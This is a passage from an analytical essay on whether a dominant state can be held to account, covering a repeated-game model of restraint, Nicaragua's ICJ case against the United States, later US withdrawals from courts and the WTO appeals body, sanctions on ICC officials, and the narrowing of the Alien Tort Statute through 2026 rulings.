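A simple repeated game shows how much a powerful state's restraint depends on its need for partners. Suppose a leading state gets benefits worth 10 a year from working with its partners, and that it values each year's benefits at 80% of the previous year's. In any year it can break the rules and gain an extra 15 immediately, but its partners then stop cooperating for good, and it gets only what it can produce alone. A loss of 1 in every future year counts today as 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4.

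| Yearly benefit when acting alone | Loss in each later year | What the losses count for today | Immediate gain from breaking the rules | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 15 | Keeping the rules |
| 7 | 3 | 12 | 15 | Breaking them |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Breaking them |

The general rule is that cooperation holds while

*immediate gain < d ÷ (1 − d) × yearly loss*

where *d* is the weight on next year's benefits compared with this year's, here 0.8. With these numbers the state keeps the rules only if losing its partners would cost it more than 3.75 a year. Nothing about its character or its temptations changes between the rows of the table. It simply needs its partners less, as it might if AI could supply what they now provide.

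A short-sighted government will break the rules even when it needs others badly. If it values each year at half the year before, a yearly loss of 6 counts for only 6 today, well below the gain of 15. How long its partners keep punishing it matters as much. In the first row, they have to hold out for at least five years, because the losses over four years come to about 14 and the government still gains from breaking the rules. Punishment also hurts the partners, since they give up the benefits of cooperation too. France and Germany held out against Washington for less than two years, and a government that foresaw this would have had little to fear from them.

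The game also leaves most outsiders unprotected, since a country with no valuable cooperation to withhold is safe only if a government whose cooperation matters will punish the leader on its behalf. Partners have often accepted the leader's mistreatment of third parties in exchange for being treated well themselves. In the Chagos Islands, one such partner, Britain, carried out the mistreatment itself.

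## Whether international courts can bind a superpower

Nicaragua's case against the United States is still the clearest test of whether a court can bind a superpower against its will. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice in April 1984, when Washington was already arming rebels against the Nicaraguan government. Nicaragua was a poor country of just over three million people and had almost nothing that the United States needed. Two years later, the court ruled in its favor on nearly every point.

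### The mines and the lawsuit

The Court can judge a state only if that state has consented. Two governments may agree to submit a particular dispute, such as one over a border. A treaty may contain a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court. A state may also accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, which means consenting in advance to lawsuits from any other state that has done the same.

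The United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in a declaration of August 1946, with conditions. One condition excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless every member that the decision would affect also took part in the case. The declaration was to last five years and then continue until six months after the United States gave notice to end it, wording the Court later had to interpret.

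The quarrel began after the Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, overthrew the dictator Anastasio Somoza in July 1979. According to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the United States at first gave the new government economic aid, but stopped in 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. Opponents of the Sandinistas, many of them from Somoza's National Guard, formed armed bands that became known as the Contras. The United States supported them secretly at first, but by 1983 Congress was openly budgeting money for them.

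In late 1983 or early 1984, President Ronald Reagan authorised the CIA to mine Nicaragua's harbours. People paid by the CIA laid the mines in or near three ports, supervised by American agents. The United States did not publicly warn shipping. The explosions injured people, damaged property and pushed up insurance rates. On 4 April 1984 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the mining.

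Two days later George Shultz, the secretary of state, wrote to the UN that the 1946 declaration would no longer cover disputes with any Central American state, starting at once and for two years. Nicaragua filed its case on 9 April. It accused the United States of using force, violating its sovereignty, interfering in its affairs and disrupting peaceful shipping, and later asked for at least $370.2 million. In May the judges refused an American request to drop the case and ordered the United States not to block or endanger access to Nicaragua's ports while the case continued.

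### The ruling on jurisdiction and the walkout

The United States argued that Shultz's letter had removed the case from the Court's jurisdiction. It also argued that Nicaragua had no right to sue, because its 1929 declaration to the Court's predecessor had never taken full effect. Nicaragua could not show that it had completed the last formality.

In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1984), the International Court of Justice held by 15 votes to one that it could hear the case, and unanimously that nothing else prevented it from doing so. Shultz's letter failed because the United States had promised six months' notice and given three days. The judges also treated Nicaragua's 1929 declaration as valid, partly because other states had done so for decades. This was the weakest part of the ruling, and it passed by only 11 votes to five. Several of the five dissenters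 accepted jurisdiction on another ground, a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. But that treaty alone would have supported only a narrower case, mainly about shipping and trade.

The United States announced on 18 January 1985 that it would take no further part in Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice. Its letter called the court's ruling that it had jurisdiction "clearly and manifestly erroneous as to both fact and law". In May the United States gave notice that it was ending its 1956 treaty with Nicaragua. In October it withdrew its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction, with the required six months' notice, and has never restored it. France had withdrawn its own acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued over its nuclear tests in the Pacific. Britain is now the only permanent member of the Security Council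 that accepts compulsory jurisdiction.

### The judgment of June 1986

A state that stays away does not automatically lose, because the judges must still satisfy themselves that the claim is sound in fact and law. Five witnesses testified for Nicaragua, including a former CIA officer, and nobody cross-examined them. According to the International Court of Justice's press summary, the judges tried to compensate by giving particular weight to officials' statements that went against their own government's interest, and by using newspaper reports only to support other evidence. They also consulted a State Department publication that the United States had never submitted.

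The American condition about treaties with many members caused a more serious problem. The United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, which was not part of the case but would be affected by a ruling on that claim. The judges therefore decided, by 11 votes to four, that they could not apply the UN Charter. They instead applied customary international law, which applies even without a treaty and also forbids states to attack one another or intervene in one another's affairs.

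| What the judges decided | Vote |
|---|---|
| Collective self-defence did not justify the American actions | 12–3 |
| Training, arming and financing the Contras was unlawful intervention | 12–3 |
| The attacks on Nicaraguan territory and the mining were unlawful uses of force | 12–3 |
| The United States should have made the mines' existence and location known | 14–1 |
| A manual it gave the Contras encouraged breaches of humanitarian law | 14–1 |
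| The United States must stop, and must pay for the injury caused by breaches of customary law | 12–3 |

The dissenters in the 12–3 votes came from the United States, Britain and Japan. Stephen Schwebel, the American, sided with the majority on the missing warning and the manual. He also wrote a very long dissent arguing that his colleagues had underrated Nicaragua's part in arming the Salvadoran rebels. Later accounts by Sandinista officials partly supported this argument. But the majority held that supplying weapons to rebels was not an "armed attack" of the kind that entitles other states to use force in reply.

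Nicaragua got only part of what it wanted. The judges refused to treat the Contras' killings and kidnappings as American acts, because paying and arming a force is not the same as directing its operations. They left the amount of compensation for later.

### Vetoes and an abandoned claim

Under the UN Charter, if a state does not comply with a judgment of the Court, the state that won the case can ask the Security Council to act. Nicaragua did so, and in October 1986 eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply. The United States vetoed it, as it had vetoed a similar resolution in July. Nicaragua's case then went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions of this kind are not binding. The Assembly urged compliance by 94 votes to three, with 47 abstentions and only the United States, Israel and El Salvador against.

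The United States never paid. Nicaraguan voters removed the Sandinistas in February 1990, and the new president, Violeta Chamorro, needed American aid to rebuild the economy. In September 1991 her government told the Court that it was dropping the case. The same month, Washington forgave about $260 million of Nicaragua's debt. It gave this relief to a friendly government in need, on terms it chose, and never accepted that it owed anything. The relief can be seen as a settlement only in the loose sense that Nicaragua got something of value around the time it gave up a claim.

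### What the judgment changed

Those who think the United States ignored the Court can cite Congress's funding of the Contras. On 25 June 1986, two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives voted 221 to 209 to give them $100 million. The Senate agreed in August, after the judgment, and the funding became law in October, when the United States was already under a legal duty to stop such support.

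Paul Reichler, one of Nicaragua's lawyers, has credited the case with helping to turn Congress against the war. The timing supports this better for 1984, when Nicaragua filed the case, than for 1986, when the Court gave its judgment. In April 1984 the Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12, and in October Congress cut off military aid to the Contras. But the Senate voted only one day after Nicaragua filed, and many senators were angry mainly because the CIA had not properly told them about the mining. The Court's order in May might have strengthened the opposition. By 1988, when the House narrowly rejected more military aid, Central American governments had agreed on a peace plan, and the public knew that White House officials had secretly funded the Contras with profits from arms sales to Iran. Either of these is a likelier explanation for the House vote than the judgment, but the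 vote was so close that nobody can rule out that the judgment swayed a few members.

The judgment had a much clearer effect on the law. Courts and governments still cite it for the rule that a state may claim to be defending another only if that other state has declared itself the victim of an armed attack and asked for help. In later cases, including Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007, the Court also used the judgment's test for when a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. The United States still rejects part of this law, holding that any unlawful use of force, however small, can justify self-defence. Other countries' lawyers can quote the Court against it, which gives critics of a superpower a more settled standard. Nicaraguans got no money from the judgment, and nobody can say how many later interventions it prevented.

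### Closing the door after a lawsuit

After leaving compulsory jurisdiction, the United States could still be sued at the Court under treaties with clauses allowing lawsuits. It had used such clauses itself to sue Iran after Iranian militants seized its embassy staff in Tehran in 1979. It brought that case under two agreements, one attached to the convention on diplomats and the other to the convention on consulates, and under a 1955 treaty of friendship with Iran. It won in 1980, and has since withdrawn from both agreements and the treaty.

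The United States withdrew from the consular agreement first. American police had arrested dozens of Mexicans without telling them, as the convention requires, that they could contact their consulate, and courts had sentenced them to death. In the Avena case of 2004, the Court found breaches affecting 51 of them and required the United States to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply in February 2005. A week later, his government withdrew from the agreement under which Mexico had sued.

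Compliance then depended on American law. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the judgment was not directly enforceable in American courts and that the president could not make Texas obey it. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August. But the judgment did help at least one other prisoner, whose sentence Oklahoma's governor had commuted in 2004, partly because of it.

Iran used its 1955 treaty with the United States to challenge, at the International Court of Justice, the sanctions that President Donald Trump restored in 2018. On 3 October the court unanimously ordered the United States to let through medicine, food and parts needed for safe air travel. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. It also left the agreement on diplomatic disputes under which Palestine had just sued over the American embassy's move to Jerusalem. Ending the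 treaty did not stop cases already under way, and in 2023 the court found that the United States had breached the treaty in its treatment of some Iranian companies' assets.

These withdrawals fit a cycle that Keohane described. Where institutions are weak, arrangements for accountability are never quite settled, and those who do badly under them try to replace them if they have the resources. American governments have followed the legal procedures for leaving, which suggests they see some value in keeping to the rules. But the right to leave means that a government that loses one lawsuit can remove the legal basis for the next.

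### China and Russia

China and Russia have also defied international rulings. In 2013 the Philippines took China to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China refused to take part. In July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for its claim to historic rights over resources in most of the South China Sea. China called the ruling null and void and kept the artificial islands it had built there.

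Filipino fishermen did return to Scarborough Shoal, one of the disputed sites, that October, after the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, visited Beijing and set the award aside in favour of better relations. China later restricted access again. The award may have given Duterte something to trade, but he got the fishermen access by agreeing not to press the ruling.

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the International Court of Justice ordered it to suspend its military operations, by 13 votes to two, with only the Russian and Chinese judges against. Russia had boycotted the hearing, and it went on fighting. The court can judge only states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and only on the questions their consent covers. Ukraine therefore had to bring its case under the Genocide Convention, which has a clause allowing lawsuits, by arguing that Russia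 had falsely accused it of genocide to justify the war. In 2024 the judges decided that the convention did not let them rule on whether the invasion was lawful, so even if Russia had obeyed the order, it would no longer have been bound by it.

Russia has not defied every ruling. In 2013 it seized the Greenpeace ship Arctic Sunrise and detained the 30 people aboard during a protest at an Arctic oil platform. It boycotted the case the Netherlands brought, but freed the crew under a general amnesty, returned the ship, and in 2019 paid €2.7 million to settle. These were much smaller concessions than ending a war would be.

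### The loss of the WTO's appeals court

Grant and Keohane had good evidence for treating the WTO as the major exception among the weak restraints on great powers. President Bush put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the tariffs in November 2003. The European Union was ready to put duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, some of them chosen from states that mattered in the coming presidential election. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month of the ruling.

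The WTO's Appellate Body needed three judges to hear an appeal, and members had to agree unanimously on each appointment. The United States began to block appointments, complaining that the judges missed deadlines and invented obligations that no government had agreed to. Some trade lawyers thought part of this complaint was fair. The Obama administration blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked all appointments. By December 2019 only one judge remained, and the body could no longer hear appeals. The Biden administration kept up the block, and by early 2025 the United States had rejected more than 80 requests to start filling the seats.

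A government that loses before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the WTO has no working appeals body. In December 2022 a panel found that Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs broke WTO rules. The United States rejected the finding and appealed the next month. The European Union, China and dozens of other members have set up a substitute appeals system among themselves, but it does not bind the United States.

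Foreign governments can still retaliate with their own tariffs, but they can no longer get a final ruling, from judges the United States had accepted, on whether it has broken the rules and how large a penalty is fair. Without that ruling, retaliation is closer to the bargaining pressure of a nineteenth-century tariff dispute than to accountability.

### Sanctions against the judges

The United States has gone much further against the International Criminal Court (ICC), which it never joined. But the ICC can try citizens of non-member countries for crimes committed on a member's territory, and Afghanistan is a member. In 2020 the court's appeals judges let the prosecutor investigate crimes in Afghanistan, including possible crimes by Americans. In 2024 ICC judges issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The US government objects that a treaty it rejected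 should not apply to its citizens, although a foreigner who commits a crime in Afghanistan is already subject to Afghan law.

Trump issued an executive order in February 2025 allowing sanctions on ICC officials. The US most recently sanctioned two officials on 18 August 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026). AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026) identifies them as Tomoko Akane, a Japanese judge and the ICC's president, and Abdoulaye Seye, a Senegalese trial lawyer. That brought the number of judges and prosecutors sanctioned to 13.

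The United States sanctioned Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, in August 2025 for joining the 2020 ruling on Afghanistan, although the ICC had given low priority since 2021 to the part of the investigation that might involve Americans. She lost her Amazon account, credit card and Microsoft-hosted email (Whittaker, 2026, *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions*). Her cards came from banks in the Netherlands and Canada, but the banks cancelled them anyway, and without one she cannot call an Uber or book a hotel (Amos, 2026, *There Are No Bricks Here*). Prost had earlier spent five years at the UN hearing appeals from people on its al-Qaeda sanctions list, but she told Amos that she had not really understood sanctions until she experienced them.

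Friendly governments have been little help. Britain was one of nine countries that condemned the sanctions in October 2026. Novara Media's *ICC Judge Loses Access to Funds in UK Due to US Sanctions* (2026) reports that when Prost visited London soon afterwards, she could not transfer money or use Google Maps, even though she had contacted the British authorities. A bank in London or Amsterdam has far more to lose from angering Washington than from inconveniencing a judge, and the ICC cannot impose anything comparable on the United States.

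On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the ICC itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle it "brick by brick" unless it stopped threatening Americans (Global Issues, *‘Serious blow’: Guterres condemns new US sanctions on International Criminal Court*, 2026). A temporary licence lets companies keep or wind down their dealings with the court until 7 April 2027, after which anyone who provides services to it could face penalties. The State Department has presented the licence period as time for the court's members to address American concerns (Jimenez Martinez, *Regret Is Not a Defence*, 2026).

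The ICC has promised to carry on, but it conceded in *The ICC strongly rejects US sanctions against the institution* that its fate now depends partly on its 125 member states. They moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague because sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some people away. As the meeting opened on 30 November, van den Berg (2026) reported in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* that the members expected to choose who might lead talks with Washington, but not to agree on reforms. They played down the sanctions in public, though several diplomats said privately that the members could clarify whether the ICC may prosecute serving leaders of countries that have not joined. If they narrow that power, the United States will have changed the ICC's law by threatening the court.

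The sanctions have not stopped the judges so far. *What life under U.S. sanctions looks like for one ICC judge* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) reports that Prost was still hearing cases in October. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three ICC judges are suing the US government to overturn their sanctions. April will be a harder test, because a court can work around a judge's lack of a credit card more easily than it can run without banks, insurers and software.

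### How often states obey

General studies of compliance look more encouraging than this history. In a 2004 article, the American lawyer Colter Paulson examined the International Court of Justice's final judgments since 1987, of which there were just over a dozen. He found that states had carried out most of them at least substantially and had seldom defied one outright, but his period began a year after the Nicaragua judgment. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), covered the Court's judgments from its start in 1946 and put compliance at 68%. States complied most often when both sides had agreed to bring the dispute, and least often when one had used the other's general acceptance of jurisdiction to sue it.

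That difference suggests a selection problem. States tend to consent to cases they can tolerate losing. If a government would obey nine in ten rulings about fishing limits and none about wars, but lets only fishing disputes reach the Court, its compliance rate will be 90%. That rate can't be used to predict how the government would respond to losing a case about a war.

The United States behaved much like this in 1984. It had agreed with Canada to let a panel of the same Court draw their sea boundary in the Gulf of Maine, which runs through valuable fishing grounds. The panel ruled that October, giving neither country all it wanted, and both accepted the line. Six weeks later, the Court ruled that it had jurisdiction over Nicaragua's case against the United States, which then withdrew from the proceedings. Only Nicaragua's case threatened something the administration was determined to keep.

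Eric Posner, an American law professor, is more sceptical still. In *The Decline of the International Court of Justice* (2004), he observed that states were using the Court less in proportion to their number and that the major powers had largely abandoned it. Obedience may also be weak evidence of the Court's power, since a state that gives up land after losing might have been ready to do so anyway and glad to blame the judges. Posner's doubts are hard to dismiss for great powers but less convincing for smaller states, which have sometimes given up territory that mattered to them. Libya, for example, withdrew its troops from the Aouzou Strip, over which it had fought Chad, within four months of losing the case in 1994.

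Ginsburg and McAdams can explain such results without assuming that anyone punishes the loser. Suppose two states of similar strength both want a fishing ground worth 10. If one insists and the other yields, the first gets 10 and the second gets nothing. If both yield, they share it and get 5 each. If both insist, they clash and each loses 5. Each state therefore does best by insisting if it expects the other to yield, and yielding otherwise. A ruling leads both to expect the winner to insist, so the loser does best to yield.

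The same ruling does not by itself change the choice of a state so strong that it would gain 4 even from a clash. That state does better by insisting whatever its opponent does, since it gets 10 instead of 5 if the opponent yields and 4 instead of nothing if the opponent insists. Other states could change its choice by imposing penalties of more than 4 for a clash, and a ruling might help them agree to do so. Eleven members of the Security Council voted in October 1986 that the United States should obey the Court, and none of them imposed a penalty when it refused.

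## Whether foreigners can sue in a dominant state's own courts

International judges could not make the United States pay Nicaragua, but American governments usually obey American judges, carrying out their orders and paying any damages from public funds. A foreigner who wins in a federal court therefore does not need an ally strong enough to punish the United States.

Foreigners can seldom sue a powerful state outside its own courts, because each country's courts generally treat other states as immune. When Italian courts let victims of Nazi forced labour claim compensation from Germany, Germany took Italy to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2012, by 12 votes to three, that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. An Iraqi tortured by Americans therefore has little hope of suing the United States in Iraq and has to try an American court.

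A foreigner suing in a dominant state's own courts needs at least a court with jurisdiction, which is the power to hear that kind of case, and a cause of action, which is a legal right to sue over that kind of wrong. If a law forbids dumping waste in a river but lets only officials enforce it, a fisherman who loses his catch has no cause of action under that law, even if he can prove the offence. Anyone who sues the US government also needs its consent.

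### A law for offended diplomats

For decades, foreigners' best hope in American courts was the Alien Tort Statute, which Congress passed in 1789. It gives federal courts jurisdiction over civil suits by foreigners "for a tort only, committed in violation of the law of nations" or of an American treaty. A tort is a wrong for which a court can order compensation, and the law of nations is the old name for international law.

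The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) traces the law to two insults to foreign diplomats in the 1780s. A man assaulted the secretary of the French legation in Philadelphia, and France's minister threatened to leave the country. Then a New York constable entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest one of his servants. The national government had no court that could hear such cases. It had asked the states to let their courts do so, but only one had agreed.

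Congress opened American courts to foreigners when the United States was a weak country that could not risk offending France or the Netherlands, much as a sceptic about accountability would expect.

Hardly anyone used the law for almost two centuries. Then Joel Filártiga, a doctor who opposed Paraguay's dictatorship, and his daughter Dolly discovered that a former Paraguayan police chief was living in New York. They accused him of torturing Joel's 17-year-old son to death. In 1980 a federal appeals court let them sue, because torture violated international law wherever it happened. They never collected the roughly $10 million they won, but other victims soon brought similar cases, first against foreign officials and later against companies.

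Congress added the Torture Victim Protection Act in 1991. It gives victims, including Americans, an explicit right to sue individuals who torture or kill. But it covers only people who act with the authority of a foreign nation, so victims cannot use it against American officials carrying out American policy.

### How the Supreme Court narrowed the law

The Supreme Court first interpreted the Alien Tort Statute in 2004, in a case about an American operation abroad. In 1990, Mexicans working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration abducted Humberto Álvarez-Machaín, a Mexican doctor, and flew him to Texas to face charges over the murder of an American agent. After a judge acquitted him, he sued the United States and one of the abductors, José Francisco Sosa.

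He lost both claims. The one against the government failed because Congress had accepted liability for federal employees' wrongs but excluded injuries that happen in a foreign country. On the claim against Sosa, the justices said the 1789 law gave courts jurisdiction without creating any causes of action. But they thought the Congress of 1789 had expected judges to hear a few claims straight away. It probably had in mind three offences that the English jurist William Blackstone had listed in 1769: violating safe conducts, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.

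The Court said judges could cautiously add modern offences, using a two-step test. First, the rule the defendant broke had to be about as clearly defined and widely accepted as Blackstone's three. Second, the judge had to decide whether allowing such lawsuits was prudent, given their effect on foreign policy and the role of Congress. Álvarez-Machaín's claim failed at the first step because international law had no settled rule against a brief illegal detention.

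Three later rulings shut out most of the victims who might have passed this test.

| Case | Who sued | What the ruling closed |
|---|---|---|
| *Kiobel* (2013) | Nigerians who accused the oil company Shell of helping their government to attack protesters | Claims about violations outside the United States |
| *Jesner* (2018) | Victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories, who accused a Jordanian bank of financing the attackers | Claims against foreign companies |
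| *Nestlé* (2021) | Malians trafficked as children to cocoa farms in Ivory Coast | Claims whose only link to the United States is general corporate decisions made there |

*Kiobel* reduced outsiders' chances of suing more than any other ruling because it limited claims over conduct abroad, where a powerful state and its companies mostly injure foreigners. Far fewer people sued under the Alien Tort Statute afterwards.

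### The end of new claims in *Cisco v. Doe*

The plaintiffs in *Cisco* practise Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government outlawed in 1999. They alleged that Cisco, a Californian technology company, designed and helped build China's "Golden Shield", a surveillance system that identified Falun Gong members from their internet use. According to their complaint, Cisco marketed its products in China as useful against the movement, and engineers in San Jose kept improving the system. Chinese officials allegedly used it to find, arrest and torture thousands of people. The plaintiffs sued in 2011, and 15 years later no court had tried the facts.

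On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that courts may not create any new cause of action under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, relied on the separation of powers. Congress decides who may sue over what, and the Constitution specifically gives it the power to define offences against the law of nations. The president and Congress run foreign policy, yet a suit under international law generally requires a judge to examine what a foreign government did, even if the defendant is an American company.

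Barrett then applied a rule that the Court had developed since 2004 in other kinds of case. Under this rule, judges must not create a new right to sue if they can find even one sound reason to think that Congress might not want it. In these cases, the risk to foreign relations is always one such reason. Congress's torture law is another, since it shows that Congress had considered the subject and chosen a narrower remedy. Barrett concluded that no claim could ever pass the second step of the 2004 test, and called the class of acceptable new claims "a null set". By eight votes to one, the Court also held that the torture law does not cover people who only help a torturer.

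Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both points, and Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined her on the Alien Tort Statute. The majority had not ruled out claims for Blackstone's three offences, and Sotomayor asked why judges could hear those claims, which Congress never wrote down, but no others of the same kind. She also cited officials of the 1790s, including Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state. He thought the law covered Americans who had abducted slaves from Spanish Florida and French Haiti, although this fitted none of the three offences.

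Sotomayor argued that refusing a remedy can also harm foreign relations, as it had in the 1780s. The Philippines and Papua New Guinea had urged American courts to hear cases brought by their citizens. In the Cisco case, Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the lawsuit. She would have let judges dismiss the cases that endangered foreign relations and hear the rest.

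Sotomayor's account of the history is more convincing. Barrett's argument depends mainly on a modern view of what judges may do, and that view makes Blackstone's three offences hard to justify as well. But the majority's view is now the law, and it leaves foreigners very few grounds to sue. Few people harmed by a superpower today are ambassadors, victims of pirates, or holders of a safe conduct, which is a government's promise of protected passage, for example to an enemy merchant in wartime.

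Some other routes remain. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* predicts that victims will rely on the torture law, a law against human trafficking, and claims under foreign law. The Falun Gong plaintiffs are trying to bring ordinary state-law claims under the 1789 law's grant of jurisdiction, and both they and Cisco have filed arguments about whether this is allowed, according to the same blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II*.

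### What plaintiffs won

Few plaintiffs got money even when the courts were open to them. The legal scholars Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle collected every published federal court opinion under the statute from 1789 to June 2021 and found 300 separate cases (*Has the Alien Tort Statute Made a Difference?*, Transnational Litigation Blog, 2022).

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Judgment for the plaintiffs on the claim under the statute | 52 |
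| Award of money that no court later overturned | 25 |
| Award that plaintiffs appear to have collected, always in part | 6 |
| Settlement before a judgment on the merits | 33 |

Plaintiffs won about one case in six and collected an award in one case in 50. Most cases failed because the judges found no violation of international law that they could act on. The second most common obstacle was the immunity of officials and governments.

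The count understates the law's value because companies paid to avoid trials. More than half of the 33 settlements came from suits against companies. In 2009, Shell paid $15.5 million to settle claims by relatives of Ken Saro-Wiwa and other Nigerian activists whom Nigeria's military government had executed. Barrett acknowledged the large settlements in a footnote and observed that ending the threat of liability would give defendants clarity, but ending it also takes away the plaintiffs' main bargaining power.

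Many plaintiffs told Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle that they valued other things more than money. A lawsuit let them testify in public, obtain documents from the people they accused, and hear a judge call what had happened to them a violation of international law.

Three Iraqis came closest to holding part of the American war effort to account in this way. In 2008 Suhail Al Shimari, Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e and Salah Al-Ejaili, all former prisoners at Abu Ghraib, sued CACI, a Virginia contractor. CACI had supplied interrogators to the US military at the prison. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights, an American legal group that represented the three men, theirs was the only suit by post-9/11 torture victims to reach trial. It did so only after more than 20 attempts to have it dismissed.

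The first jury could not agree on a verdict. In November 2024 a second jury found CACI liable for conspiring to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, and awarded the men $14 million each. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, upheld the verdict in March 2026, three months before the Supreme Court decided *Cisco*.

The men's lawyers then argued that the case fit piracy, one of Blackstone's three offences. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that they compared CACI to pirates, who also acted cruelly for profit, without a sovereign's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign government. The appeals judges had used the phrase "modern-day pirates" in March, but on 28 August they reversed the judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. In the Fourth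 Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), Judge Marvin Quattlebaum added that piracy means robbery on the high seas, and that a looser definition would let in every modern human rights claim. The men lost after 18 years because they no longer had a right to sue, though the judges did not reject the jury's findings about what had happened.

### Suing the government itself

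The companies in these cases were easier to sue than the United States. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the government unless Congress has clearly consented, and the Alien Tort Statute contains no such consent. In a 1946 law, Congress accepted liability for many injuries caused by federal employees, but that law excludes claims arising from wartime combat, as well as claims arising in foreign countries, the exclusion that defeated Álvarez-Machaín.

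A foreigner who sues an official personally seldom does better. If the official was doing his job, the government usually replaces him as defendant, and its immunity applies again. Claims that an official violated the Constitution are an exception, but the Supreme Court has nearly stopped allowing them. In 2010 a US border agent standing in Texas shot and killed Sergio Hernández, a 15-year-old Mexican who was on the Mexican side of the border. The United States refused to prosecute the agent or extradite him to Mexico. In 2020 the Court ruled by five votes to four that the boy's parents could not sue, partly because a lawsuit might interfere with foreign relations, although Mexico had supported the parents.

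Even when the government has consented to be sued, a judge may decide that the case raises a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the Clinton administration had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied the link and sued, but in 2010 an appeals court in Washington held that judges could not second-guess the decision to attack. The same court dismissed a suit over the 2012 drone strike in Yemen whose victims' relatives also sued in Germany. In a separate opinion in 2017, Judge Janice Rogers Brown called congressional oversight of such strikes "a joke", though she agreed that precedent required the dismissal.

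The doctrine has limits. In an earlier round of the Abu Ghraib case, *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Inc.* (2016), the Fourth Circuit held that judges could rule on conduct that was unlawful when it happened, even if the military controlled it. That helps torture victims more than air strike victims, because no commander has discretion to order torture, while choosing a target is a military judgement.

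A government can get a lawsuit dismissed before the court considers its merits by arguing that the case would expose state secrets. Khaled El-Masri, the German whom the CIA had imprisoned by mistake, sued in Virginia years before he won against Macedonia in Europe. The US government made this argument, and the court dismissed the suit in 2006 without deciding whether his story was true, although newspapers had already reported much of it. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

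Foreigners have won one major victory over the United States government in its own courts. In 2006 Congress and President George W. Bush stripped federal courts of the power to hear petitions for release from foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four, in *Boumediene v. Bush*, that the Constitution guaranteed the prisoners a hearing. That November a judge ordered the release of Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian, who went to France in 2009. So American judges can overrule both elected branches on behalf of people who have no vote and no powerful allies. But a right to challenge detention does not help people killed in air strikes, and the ruling depended on the unusual degree of American control over Guantánamo. In 2010 an appeals court refused the same right to foreigners whom the United States held at Bagram in Afghanistan.

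### The boat strike case

*Burnley v. United States* tests what legal remedies remain for such people's families. On 14 October 2025 an American missile destroyed a boat travelling from Venezuela to Trinidad and killed all six people aboard. The families of Chad Joseph, 26, and Rishi Samaroo, 41, believe the two men were among the dead. Both were Trinidadians who had been fishing and doing farm work in Venezuela. The strike was part of a campaign against boats that Washington accused of carrying drugs. By late June 2026 the campaign had killed an estimated 215 people in 66 attacks.

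Joseph's mother, Lenore Burnley, and Samaroo's sister, Sallycar Korasingh, sued in Boston on 27 January 2026. OPB's *Families of killed men file first U.S. federal lawsuit over drug boat* (2026) reported that this was the first federal lawsuit over the strikes. The administration says that it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the boats are lawful targets. The *Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Constitutional Rights prepared for the families, denies that any such conflict exists. It also says that the US government has published no evidence against the people aboard, and that Trinidad's government knew of nothing linking Joseph or Samaroo to crime.

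The families first relied on both the Alien Tort Statute and the Death on the High Seas Act. Congress passed the second law in 1920. It lets a dead person's representative sue over a death caused by a "wrongful act" more than three nautical miles from the American shore, so the families did not have to persuade a judge to create a cause of action. Other maritime laws contain the government's consent to be sued. But the 1920 act compensates relatives only for financial losses, such as the earnings of the person who died. It also applies only at sea, so the families could not have used it if the missile had hit a house in Venezuela.

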